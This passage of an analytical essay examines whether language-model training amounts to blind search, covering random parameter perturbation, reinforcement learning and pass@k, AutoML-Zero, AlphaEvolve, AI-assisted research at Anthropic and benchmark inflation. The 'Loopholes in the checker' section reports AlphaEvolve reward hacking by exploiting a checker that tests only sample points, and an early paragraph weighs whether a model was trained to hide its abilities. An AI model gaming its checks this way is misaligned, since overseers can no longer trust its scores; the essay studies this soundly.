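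About three fifths of the newly correct answers therefore came from fixing the formatting. Even the remaining 12.3 per cent may overstate what the random changes contributed, because RandOpt had 50 votes and the original model had one attempt. This result covers one model on one benchmark, and formatting also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gains. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci found clearer signs of better reasoning on Countdown and OlympiadBench, where their own method fixed answers with wrong content.

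Another possible explanation is that someone had trained the model to hide its abilities and the noise undid that training. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely, because RandOpt also improved the base version of Olmo 3, whose training data and methods are public. Olmo 3's score on MATH-500 rose from 31.3 to 59.3.

### Why pretraining makes guessing easier

RandOpt fails without pretraining. It scored close to zero on untrained networks at every size Gan and Isola tried. It also didn't improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, and it only slightly improved a Qwen model with 0.5 billion. Large gains on Countdown began at around 1.5 billion parameters.

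Gan and Isola attribute this to how common good changes are. They made 500 random changes to Qwen models of different sizes and counted how many left the model performing at least as well as the original. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, none of the changes did so on GSM8K and 8 per cent did on Countdown. In the largest, with 32 billion, 64 per cent did on GSM8K and 60 per cent on Countdown. They describe a large pretrained model as surrounded by a "thicket" of solutions, whereas a search from scratch has to find a needle in a haystack.

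Changes that help with one task tend to hurt others, so different copies of the model make different mistakes. This is one reason a vote among the copies works well.

A much smaller experiment suggests how thickets form. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then made 1,000 randomly changed copies and looked for ones that could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, none of the copies continued the line well. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies continued it in many different ways, and some were right. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so the random changes didn't help. Variety in the pretraining data therefore seems to matter, though Gan and Isola leave open whether it also creates thickets in language models.

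Zhang, Yang and Kasneci asked whether the good guesses could be combined into one model, to avoid running 50. Simply averaging them works badly, because changes that fix different problems can interfere with each other. Their method, CoRP, starts from 500 guesses and gives more weight to high-scoring changes that are compatible with the rest. It then tests the combined change on problems it has not used, and keeps the original model if there is no reliable improvement. If the change passes, CoRP can make new guesses around the improved model, mostly in directions that looked promising.

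CoRP reached an average score of 50.0, slightly above GRPO's 48.8, with about 15 per cent of RandOpt's compute. It did so by using the scores of earlier guesses to help decide which changes to make and where to look next, which makes its search less blind than RandOpt's.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

If a few thousand random changes can rival reinforcement learning, perhaps reinforcement learning mostly brings out what pretraining has already put in the model. Researchers disagree about this, and much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, then for one problem

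pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 1 per cent of its attempts. Reinforcement learning raises the rate to 50 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 1 to 25 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first but can never solve the second, so its average is about 50 per cent. Training can therefore greatly improve a model's score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve.

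In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their starting models on a single attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on one attempt, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

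A model with hundreds of attempts could guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained correct reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

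They conclude that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Part of the evidence for this is thin. They measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, but only for two problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, extends the range of problems it can solve. So the limit they found applies to a model learning from its own attempts, and they leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would overcome it.

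Liu, Diao and colleagues took the opposite side a month later in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can reason about. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that models gain new abilities, because training on simpler sub-tasks lets them build complex solutions that were absent from the base model. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the whole problem about 12 per cent of the time.

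Whether this is a new ability is a matter of degree. Every step was already possible, but the full solution was so rare that nobody would have seen it in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce correct reasoning given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024, which is a realistic number. This is a fair reply for the problems they tested, but it depends on how many attempts count as realistic. A model that is correct once in 256 attempts is also nearly useless unless a reliable checker can pick out the right answer.

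*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, reports that training on random or incorrect rewards can sometimes improve a model. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned from its rewards. Gan and Isola offer a partial explanation: on some tasks, most random changes to the parameters help, so even a step in the wrong direction may improve the model.

### What changes in the answers

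In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters using GRPO, then tested both versions on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised the share of correct answers from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

They then ran the two models side by side on the same text. The base model chose the next token unless the two models ranked different tokens as most likely, in which case they used the trained model's top token. Doing this for about 4 per cent of tokens raised the score to 18.4 per cent, which recovered roughly nine tenths of the gain from training.

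These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own. Four per cent of that is about 250 choices per answer, and each one affects what the base model writes next.

Some of the gain was shallow. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35 per cent of the gain. The later choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the base model's score fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. The rest of the gain depended on making the right choice at the right point, and most of the choices borrowed from the trained model in successful answers were ordinary words.

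Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested the idea that training simply makes the base model's most probable answers more likely. They used power sampling, which favours answers that are already probable. At their setting, an answer twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. On an easier benchmark, power sampling recovered only about a fifth of the gain from training, and it brought no consistent gain on AIME. So if reinforcement learning selects from what the base model can do, it does more than favour the most likely answers, because the rewards supply information about which less likely choices are worth making.

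The base and trained models scored almost the same on pass@256, at 61.6 and 61.4 per cent, which broadly supports Yue and colleagues' finding. The combination of the two scored 67.5 per cent. It probably does outperform the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim to have found reasoning that was unavailable to the base model, and their combination has the advantage of using two models at every token.

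### Where the good candidates come from

The formula for pass@k also applies to guesses about parameters. If one random change in a thousand is good enough, 5,000 guesses have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one in a trillion is good enough, the chance is about 5 in a billion. Blind selection works when good candidates are already common, and in these experiments pretraining made them common by following gradients. Reinforcement learning has the same requirement, because it gets no signal from a problem the model never solves.

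The sceptic is right that an important stage of training involves trying things and keeping what scores well on a test that people set up. On some tasks, almost blind guessing can compete with the standard algorithms, and some of the improvement is only better formatting. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning regularly leads language models to invent new ways of reasoning, as it has led game-playing programs to discover new strategies. But most of that evidence comes from fairly small open models, and the leading companies' training runs may differ.

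But the stronger the case that reinforcement learning only selects among things a model can already do, the more of the model's ability must come from pretraining, the stage that the sceptic's description fits worst. Yue and colleagues' base models could solve hard problems before any reinforcement learning. Pretraining data can include worked solutions, so this doesn't show that the models discovered the methods themselves. It does mean that trial-and-error search, which fails on an untrained network, cannot be the main explanation of what a trained one can do.

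## How much of the work is done by tools that people specified?

People choose almost everything about a language model except the values of its parameters. They choose the architecture, the data, the loss, the checker and the optimiser, which is the version of gradient descent that turns slopes into steps. Together these choices fix the search space, the set of candidates that the search can produce. A training run that starts with a 7-billion-parameter transformer will normally end with one, even if another kind of model would suit the task better.

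So the sceptic is right that training uses tools that people specified. It is less clear how much of the result comes from those tools, or whether depending on them rules out intelligence.

### Seventeen contributions to one

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) makes the most detailed case that this dependence matters. He calls the dependence "anthropogenic debt" and lists 17 things that people contribute when a generative model solves a problem, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the optimisation method, the training task, the human feedback and the prompt. He credits the machine only with adjusting the parameters through gradient descent.

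Roitblat's argument starts from the idea of a well-structured problem, which has a fixed set of moves, a way of describing every state between the start and the finish, and a definite test for a solution. Chess is well structured, but protecting Venice from rising water is not, because someone first has to decide whether to raise the city, build barriers in the lagoon or reduce carbon emissions. Roitblat argues that when people apply AI to a problem like this, they first turn it into a well-structured one, which leaves only a simple part for the machine to do. But a general intelligence has to handle the whole range of problems that people solve, including how to frame a problem. He concludes that models this dependent on people "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent". He also thinks that current models are too basic and too dependent to pose the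 risks that worry governments, which brings him close to the last step of the sceptical claim.

Roitblat illustrates framing with a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chequerboard after two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement, but the colours of the squares are enough to show that it's impossible. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. The same reasoning works for larger boards. Roitblat holds that no step-by-step procedure produces insights of this kind. In his view, current models can repeat insights that people have published, but they could not solve an insight problem that nobody has solved before.

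Counting contributions understates the machine's share. The number of layers counts as one contribution but is only a single number, and all the architectural choices on Roitblat's list would fit on a page or two. Parameter adjustment also counts as one, but it sets 32 billion numbers in the larger Olmo 3, and the architecture is useless without it. The most important human contribution is the training data. People wrote much of the text that Olmo 3 learned from, including many explanations of how to frame and solve problems. But few of them wrote it as instructions for a model, and nobody specified what the model should learn from it.

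Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, bases a definition on a similar complaint. He estimates that an applied project rarely involves fewer than fifty hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the step size, that people choose instead of leaving them to training. He calls a system adaptive to the extent that it needs no hyperparameters set by people and still performs competitively on a wide range of tasks. He acknowledges that no system fully meets this standard. Software that tunes hyperparameters automatically has its own hyperparameters, and Kriuk counts the choice of a prompt as one too. On his account, building larger models has shifted the human work to other tasks without removing it.

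This definition is attractive because anyone can do the counting. But a simple count gives the step size and the choice of problem equal weight, although one can matter far more than the other. A fixed structure also limits a model less than Kriuk suggests. He objects that a transformer can't turn into a decision tree, a simpler model built from a series of yes-or-no questions, when a problem needs one, but a language model that can run code can write a program that trains one.

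### Starting from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google tested whether a search could work without most of the usual tools. They searched for complete learning algorithms built from 65 basic operations, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a single number. They chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

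Each candidate was a short program in three parts. Setup prepared the program's memory, Predict gave an answer for an example, and Learn changed the memory after the right answer became available. The search began with a population of between 100 and 1,000 empty programs, then repeated this cycle:

1. Delete the oldest program.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the one with the best score.
3. Usually, change the copy at random, by adding or removing an instruction, by replacing all the instructions in one part, or by altering what a single instruction works on.
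4. Score the new program by running Predict and Learn on training examples and then Predict alone on other examples, and add it to the population.

This system fits the sceptic's description more literally than any other in this debate. It randomly combined operations it was given and kept whatever did best on tests that people had set.

Real and colleagues first measured how well random search would perform. They allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the program's length, but only about one random program in ten million beat a standard method at fitting a straight-line relationship. For another trivial task, good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion. At 10,000 programs a second, the top speed they reported for one processor core, random search would take about 17 minutes to find a good program for the straight-line task and three years for the other. Evolutionary search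 was five times as efficient on the straight-line task, and its lead grew on harder ones.

The researchers then used data labelled by small neural networks with random weights. When they scored programs on a single task, the search found the right network and wrote its weights directly into the program. When they scored each program on many tasks, this no longer worked because every task needed different weights, and the search instead produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation.

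Roitblat gives backpropagation as an example of human insight, but AutoML-Zero had rediscovered it five years before he wrote. This shows that random changes and selection can arrive at an idea that people needed insight to find. It doesn't fully refute him, because he allows that brute force can solve particular cases, and the researchers had restricted the search to the operations used by a neural network trained with backpropagation.

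A larger search, spread over 10,000 processes, lifted most of these restrictions. The tasks were still tiny. Each program had to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs, which the researchers had compressed from 3,072 numbers each to between 8 and 256. In 13 of 20 runs, the search produced a program that beat a human-designed two-layer neural network. After the researchers tuned its constants, the best program classified 84.06 per cent of full-sized images correctly, compared with 82.22 per cent for the two-layer network. It used several known techniques, such as scaling every gradient to the same length. It could not have used convolution, a standard component of image networks, because no program in the search space could express it.

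A search can find a learning rule that people didn't supply. In AutoML-Zero, people supplied arithmetic, a three-part template, the tasks and the score. But the search was huge and its result was only slightly better than a very simple network, which suggests that current systems depend heavily on the tools that AutoML-Zero left out.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

Newer systems replace the random edits with edits written by a language model. The best known is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, which keeps a collection of programs, prompts language models to improve them and scores the results. Its users have to provide a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot change (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). The same paper studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months, in more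 than 2,300 experiments. The mathematicians found new solutions to research problems and have published several papers about them.

People also put a lot of work into deciding what to ask for. One problem was finding the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. Specialists at Google got better results by asking AlphaEvolve for a search program with a time limit, and improving that program together with its starting points, than by asking directly for an arrangement of spheres.

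In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much the evolutionary part of such systems adds, using nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. AlphaEvolve is not open to outsiders, so they compared their methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

The simplest method was to ask a language model for programs without showing it any earlier attempts, and keep the best. It beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied on two. A slightly more elaborate method, sequential sampling, was to show the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, picked at random rather than by score. It beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and tied on two.

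Luck may explain part of this, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem. The results also don't show that simple sampling can replace AlphaEvolve. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, no method with a $20 budget got past 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably on a much larger budget.

The more important result concerns the uncertainty inequality, a problem where the aim is to prove as low a bound as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, using a formulation that mathematicians published in 2017. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then gave all three a formulation designed by experts that was easier to optimise and covered more functions, and all three reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by roughly 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

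Deciding what to search over mattered more than the search itself, and the choice of search method made no difference to the bound. This is good evidence for the sceptic's point about tools, although it comes from reformulating a single problem.

A method designed by people also did well in a different test, in which automated systems devised procedures to help a small language model solve competition mathematics problems. The human method, which asks the model ten times and takes the most common answer, got 28.7 per cent of new problems right. The procedure that one automated system, ShinkaEvolve, had selected got 25.7 per cent, and one from another system, ADAS, got 16.0 per cent.

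### Why these proposals are not random combinations

A language model that proposes a program has already learned from a great deal of human code and mathematics. Gideoni's simplest method sampled 1,000 programs, with a useful function in the prompt, and equalled ShinkaEvolve's best result on packing circles into a square. Random search in AutoML-Zero needed about ten million programs to find one good way of fitting a straight line. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap exists because earlier training has made good candidates common, as it also does when a pretrained model's parameters are changed at random.

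Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, tested this more directly. They recorded 121 runs of four program-search systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. For 36 of the new best programs found in these runs, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The resulting programs almost never matched the original exactly, but they nearly always ran and typically reached 76 per cent of its score. Some of that score may come from the earlier program in the prompt, which had a score of its own. Even so, chance seems to have affected the details of these programs much more than whether they worked.

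In the same recordings, the searches look less inventive than their final scores suggest. The most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical settings. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numbers, with 24 trials each. For 13 of them, this matched or beat the full run's best score. The later stages of these runs therefore often achieved little that ordinary tuning could not.

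Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to help. Edits that brought in outside software, usually another tool written by people, were the most likely to raise a score. That finding is less certain because outside software was the only category where the automatic labels did not agree well with human ones.

A language model's proposals depend heavily on human work, but they aren't blind. The sceptical claim combines dependence and blindness into one complaint, although a model's combinations become less random as it absorbs more from human tools.

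### Is the human share shrinking?

Machines have begun to produce some of the tools on Roitblat's list. In 2025, Oh and colleagues reported in Nature that a program had discovered a new rule for reinforcement learning. Neural networks learned to play Atari games under a trial version of the rule. The program then calculated how a small change to the rule would improve their learning, made the change and repeated the process. The final rule did better than several that people had designed, including on some tasks that were not used in the search. Here too, the researchers had defined the range of possible rules, so the program could not have found a radically different approach to reinforcement learning.

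Language models can also make many of the choices that Kriuk counts. Gideoni and colleagues gave their methods 24 hours for each of ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. One method, sequential sampling, did at least as well as the median competitor in eight and reached the gold-medal score in two. People had set the problems, gathered the data and chosen how to score entries, but the language model wrote the programs that trained the models. The competitions were public, so the language model's training data may have included some solutions.

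Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced in September 2026 that Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, leading means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was.

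Anthropic therefore used its own models to judge how much of the work its models had done. The share of the work they did also may not reflect how important that work was, since one decision about what to study can matter more than a hundred routine experiments.

Other evidence from the company has similar problems. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its size and framing and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. He still estimates that coding agents had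 more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

METR published a more thorough study on 5 November 2026, after working with Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Human researchers remain in control and mainly use the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

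Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports several limits to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's model development has accelerated. METR's broader range runs from 1.3 to 3 times. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. Citing confidentiality, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

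Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This is much higher than 1.9, but the figures measure different things and could both be roughly right. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 0.54, of the original time, so it goes only about 1.85 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic, where people could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it.

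The description "tools that people specified" becomes less accurate each year, because the current Claude writes some of the code for the next one. But these figures don't show that AI research can proceed without people.

### Do inherited tools set machines apart from people?

People also depend on tools they did not make. A mathematician who proves a new theorem learned language from other people, and uses notation and methods that took centuries to develop. Most biologists could not build a microscope. Nobody chooses the basic layout of their own brain. If relying on inherited tools ruled out general intelligence, no individual human would have it.

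Roitblat could reply that humanity made its own tools, whereas machines got theirs from someone else. That difference is real, but the reply compares what a species achieved over thousands of years with what a single program has achieved. Roitblat himself notes that several people developed backpropagation over time. His standard requires a general intelligence to handle the full range of human problems, from first noticing a problem to checking the solution, and no single person does that either.

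Needing people to build a model is different from needing them afterwards. People settle most of Roitblat's 17 items before anyone uses the model. The main exceptions are the prompt, the choice of problem and the temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of words is. Once designers have chosen a network's number of layers, they don't need to choose again for each new task. So Roitblat's claim that such models cannot escape control does not follow from his list.

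His point about framing problems is stronger, because it concerns what a system can do, whatever its origins. In Gideoni's experiment, experts, not the search, found the better formulation. Some evidence suggests that language models' judgement about research is improving. According to gentic.news's summary of a paper Anthropic published in June 2026, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is again the company's own measurement, and choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project. According to the same summary, the things people still do better include deciding which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end.

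## What do the test scores measure?

A sceptic can accept that gradients guide training and still distrust the test scores, because developers try many models and settings and publish the version that scored best. A score that was used to choose a model is weaker evidence about that model than it seems.

### The best of a hundred equal models

Suppose that a hundred models each answer a hundred yes-or-no questions, and that every model has a 50 per cent chance of getting any question right. No model is better than another. The scores will average 50, with a standard deviation of

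√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

A single model has a 2.8 per cent chance of scoring 60 or more, but the chance that at least one of the hundred does so is 1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰, or about 94 per cent. The best score averages about 62.5. Someone who saw only that score would credit the model with 12 points of ability it doesn't have, and the model would probably score close to 50 on a hundred new questions.

For k candidates and n questions, the average inflation is at most

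√(ln k / 2n).

This gives 15 points for the example, a little above the true figure. The number of models has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. With ten thousand models instead of a hundred, the best score rises only to about 69. With a hundred models and a test of ten thousand questions, it falls to about 51. So this kind of luck can easily explain a lead of a few points on a short test, but not a large gain on a long one.

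### Testing again and again

The formula assumes that all the candidates existed before anyone saw a score. In practice, developers look at the score, change something and test again, which can inflate scores much more. Suppose someone fills in a hundred answer sheets for a test of 100 true-or-false questions by tossing coins, and has each sheet marked. If they reverse all the answers on every sheet that scores below 50, the sheets will average about 54. If they then make a combined sheet from the most common answer to each question, it will score about 79, although they know nothing about the subject.

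Developers usually protect test scores by using held-out data, which are examples kept out of training and used only for testing. Ideally, they test on these examples only once, as the Olmo 3 team did with its four reserved benchmarks. Public benchmarks fall short of this ideal because thousands of teams test on the same questions for years. In the worst case that theory allows, this reuse would make the scores nearly worthless.

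The damage has often been smaller than that. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If overuse of the old tests had caused the drop, later models' gains over earlier ones should have been smaller on the new tests. Instead, they were larger. Recht's group concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. Moritz Hardt also writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings of models tend to hold up better than their scores.

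One reason is that real models make many of the same mistakes, so a hundred of them have fewer independent chances to get lucky than a hundred people tossing coins. Developers also rarely use their feedback as thoroughly as the voting trick does.

That evidence comes from image classifiers, and companies that sell language models have more reason to pursue a high ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many private versions there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If those versions had all been equally good, the top-ranked one would have scored about two standard deviations above its true level by luck alone.

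Selection can also mislead researchers who compare training methods. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known experiment with an image network in which Adam, a popular optimiser, had done worse than plain stochastic gradient descent. The original experimenters had tried several step sizes but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Cooper's group tuned one more of those settings, the difference disappeared. A significance test would not have exposed the problem, because it measures chance variation within one search, not the effect of searching a different range. The group also designed a search procedure that guards against reaching opposite conclusions within a given computing budget, though it doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

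### When the marking is wrong

Even if a developer tests a model only once, the score depends on whether the test marks answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model's repair has to pass a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 82 (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up about a sixth of the benchmark, but the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the problems outside the audit.

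The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data. Flawed tests lower scores and earlier exposure raises them, but the two effects don't simply cancel, because a model that has memorized the only repair a test accepts can pass where a better programmer fails. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is still evidence that a model can repair a good deal of real software. But near the top of the scale, a difference of a few points could reflect memorization as easily as skill.

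Moving to a newer benchmark didn't solve the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI judged about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 hard questions. One requires translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another is about the tendons attached to a particular bone in a hummingbird. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent and OpenAI's stronger o1 scored 8 per cent. By the end of January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3 per cent and GPT-5 had reached 25.3 per cent.

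Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (University of Sydney, 2026) that this rise doesn't bring models closer to human intelligence. A bar exam predicts whether a person will make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. In their view, this doesn't hold for a language model, whose score measures only performance on the test. Developers optimise for leaderboards, which Riemer and Peter compare to cramming, so models have become better at the kinds of question the exam contains. They also call discussion of superintelligence science fiction, which brings them close to the sceptical claim.

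Choosing the luckiest of many models can't explain the rise in scores. On 2,500 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 3 per cent has a standard deviation of about a third of a percentage point, so the best of a million such models would score only about 2 points higher by luck.

The way the organisers chose the questions may explain part of the rise in scores. Suppose two equally good models can each answer half of a large pool of questions, and whether one can answer a question has no bearing on whether the other can. If we delete every question the first can answer, it will score zero on the remainder while the second still scores 50 per cent. A new model can therefore beat the ones used for filtering without being better overall. The questions real models can answer overlap much more than this, so the effect is probably smaller, but it makes the low starting scores a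 poor baseline.

Riemer and Peter attribute the rise in scores to adaptation, which could mean that a model memorised leaked answers or that it learned more anatomy and Hebrew. Memorised answers are useless elsewhere, but knowing more anatomy would help with other questions about hummingbirds. We could tell which happened by testing the model on new questions of the same kind, written after it finished training. Riemer and Peter cite no such test, so they have shown only that the rise could be due to memorised answers.

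They have a stronger case about what the exam leaves out. Mathematics makes up 41 per cent of it, and no question tests whether a model can counsel a nervous client. The exam's creators accept that high accuracy alone would not suggest artificial general intelligence or the ability to do research independently. The score of 38 per cent supports the narrower claim that, among expert questions with definite answers, the model could answer many that earlier models could not.

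### Loopholes in the checker

A search can also find mistakes that the test's writers never noticed. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. They saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the test's writers did not intend.

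Some loopholes came from approximations. A problem may require a function that is positive everywhere, but a program can't test infinitely many points, so the checker tests a selection. Suppose that it tests only whole numbers. The function

f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(πx)

equals 0.1 at every whole number and passes. Halfway between them it is −0.9. A search that keeps whatever scores best will favour such a function if breaking the rule between the tested points allows a higher score. Other loopholes came from checkers that relied on the answers of cheap, unreliable language models.

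The sceptic's complaint about tests is right in these cases, since the high score showed only that the checker was bad. But people could find the faults and write a better checker. An exact checker is easy to write for some problems, such as the kissing-number problem, where anyone can calculate the distances between the spheres. An arrangement that passes and has more spheres than any known before is a discovery, however many programs failed first.

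Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. They also list the problems where it fell short, so readers can judge the success rate. They consider it good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

They also found that a small hint can make a big difference. On one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre constructions at first. After they told it that a construction of a certain better size existed, but not how to build it, it eventually found several. Nobody can give that hint about an unsolved problem, because the best possible size is unknown.

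### Problems nobody had solved

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models on 68 open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them within a fixed budget. Models solved 5 in total across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000. The models could not have memorised the answers unless an old paper contained a solution that had been overlooked.

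OpenAI's announcements were more spectacular and harder to interpret. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented proofs and credited their mathematical arguments to a model, while OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

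On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

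Choosing the best of a hundred test scores favours lucky ones, which fall back towards the average on the next test. Choosing 722 manuscripts out of thousands of attempts doesn't have the same effect, because a correct proof stays correct no matter how many attempts failed. But we need to know about the failures to work out how often the model succeeds. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

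The number of attempts also matters when the checking is imperfect. Suppose a model claims to have solved 4,000 problems and is right about 400. If reviewers miss 5 per cent of the faulty proofs, they will accept 180 of the 3,600 faulty ones, and 31 per cent of the accepted results will be wrong. If they miss only one in 10,000, they will probably accept none. The value of the 722 manuscripts therefore depends on how carefully they are checked.

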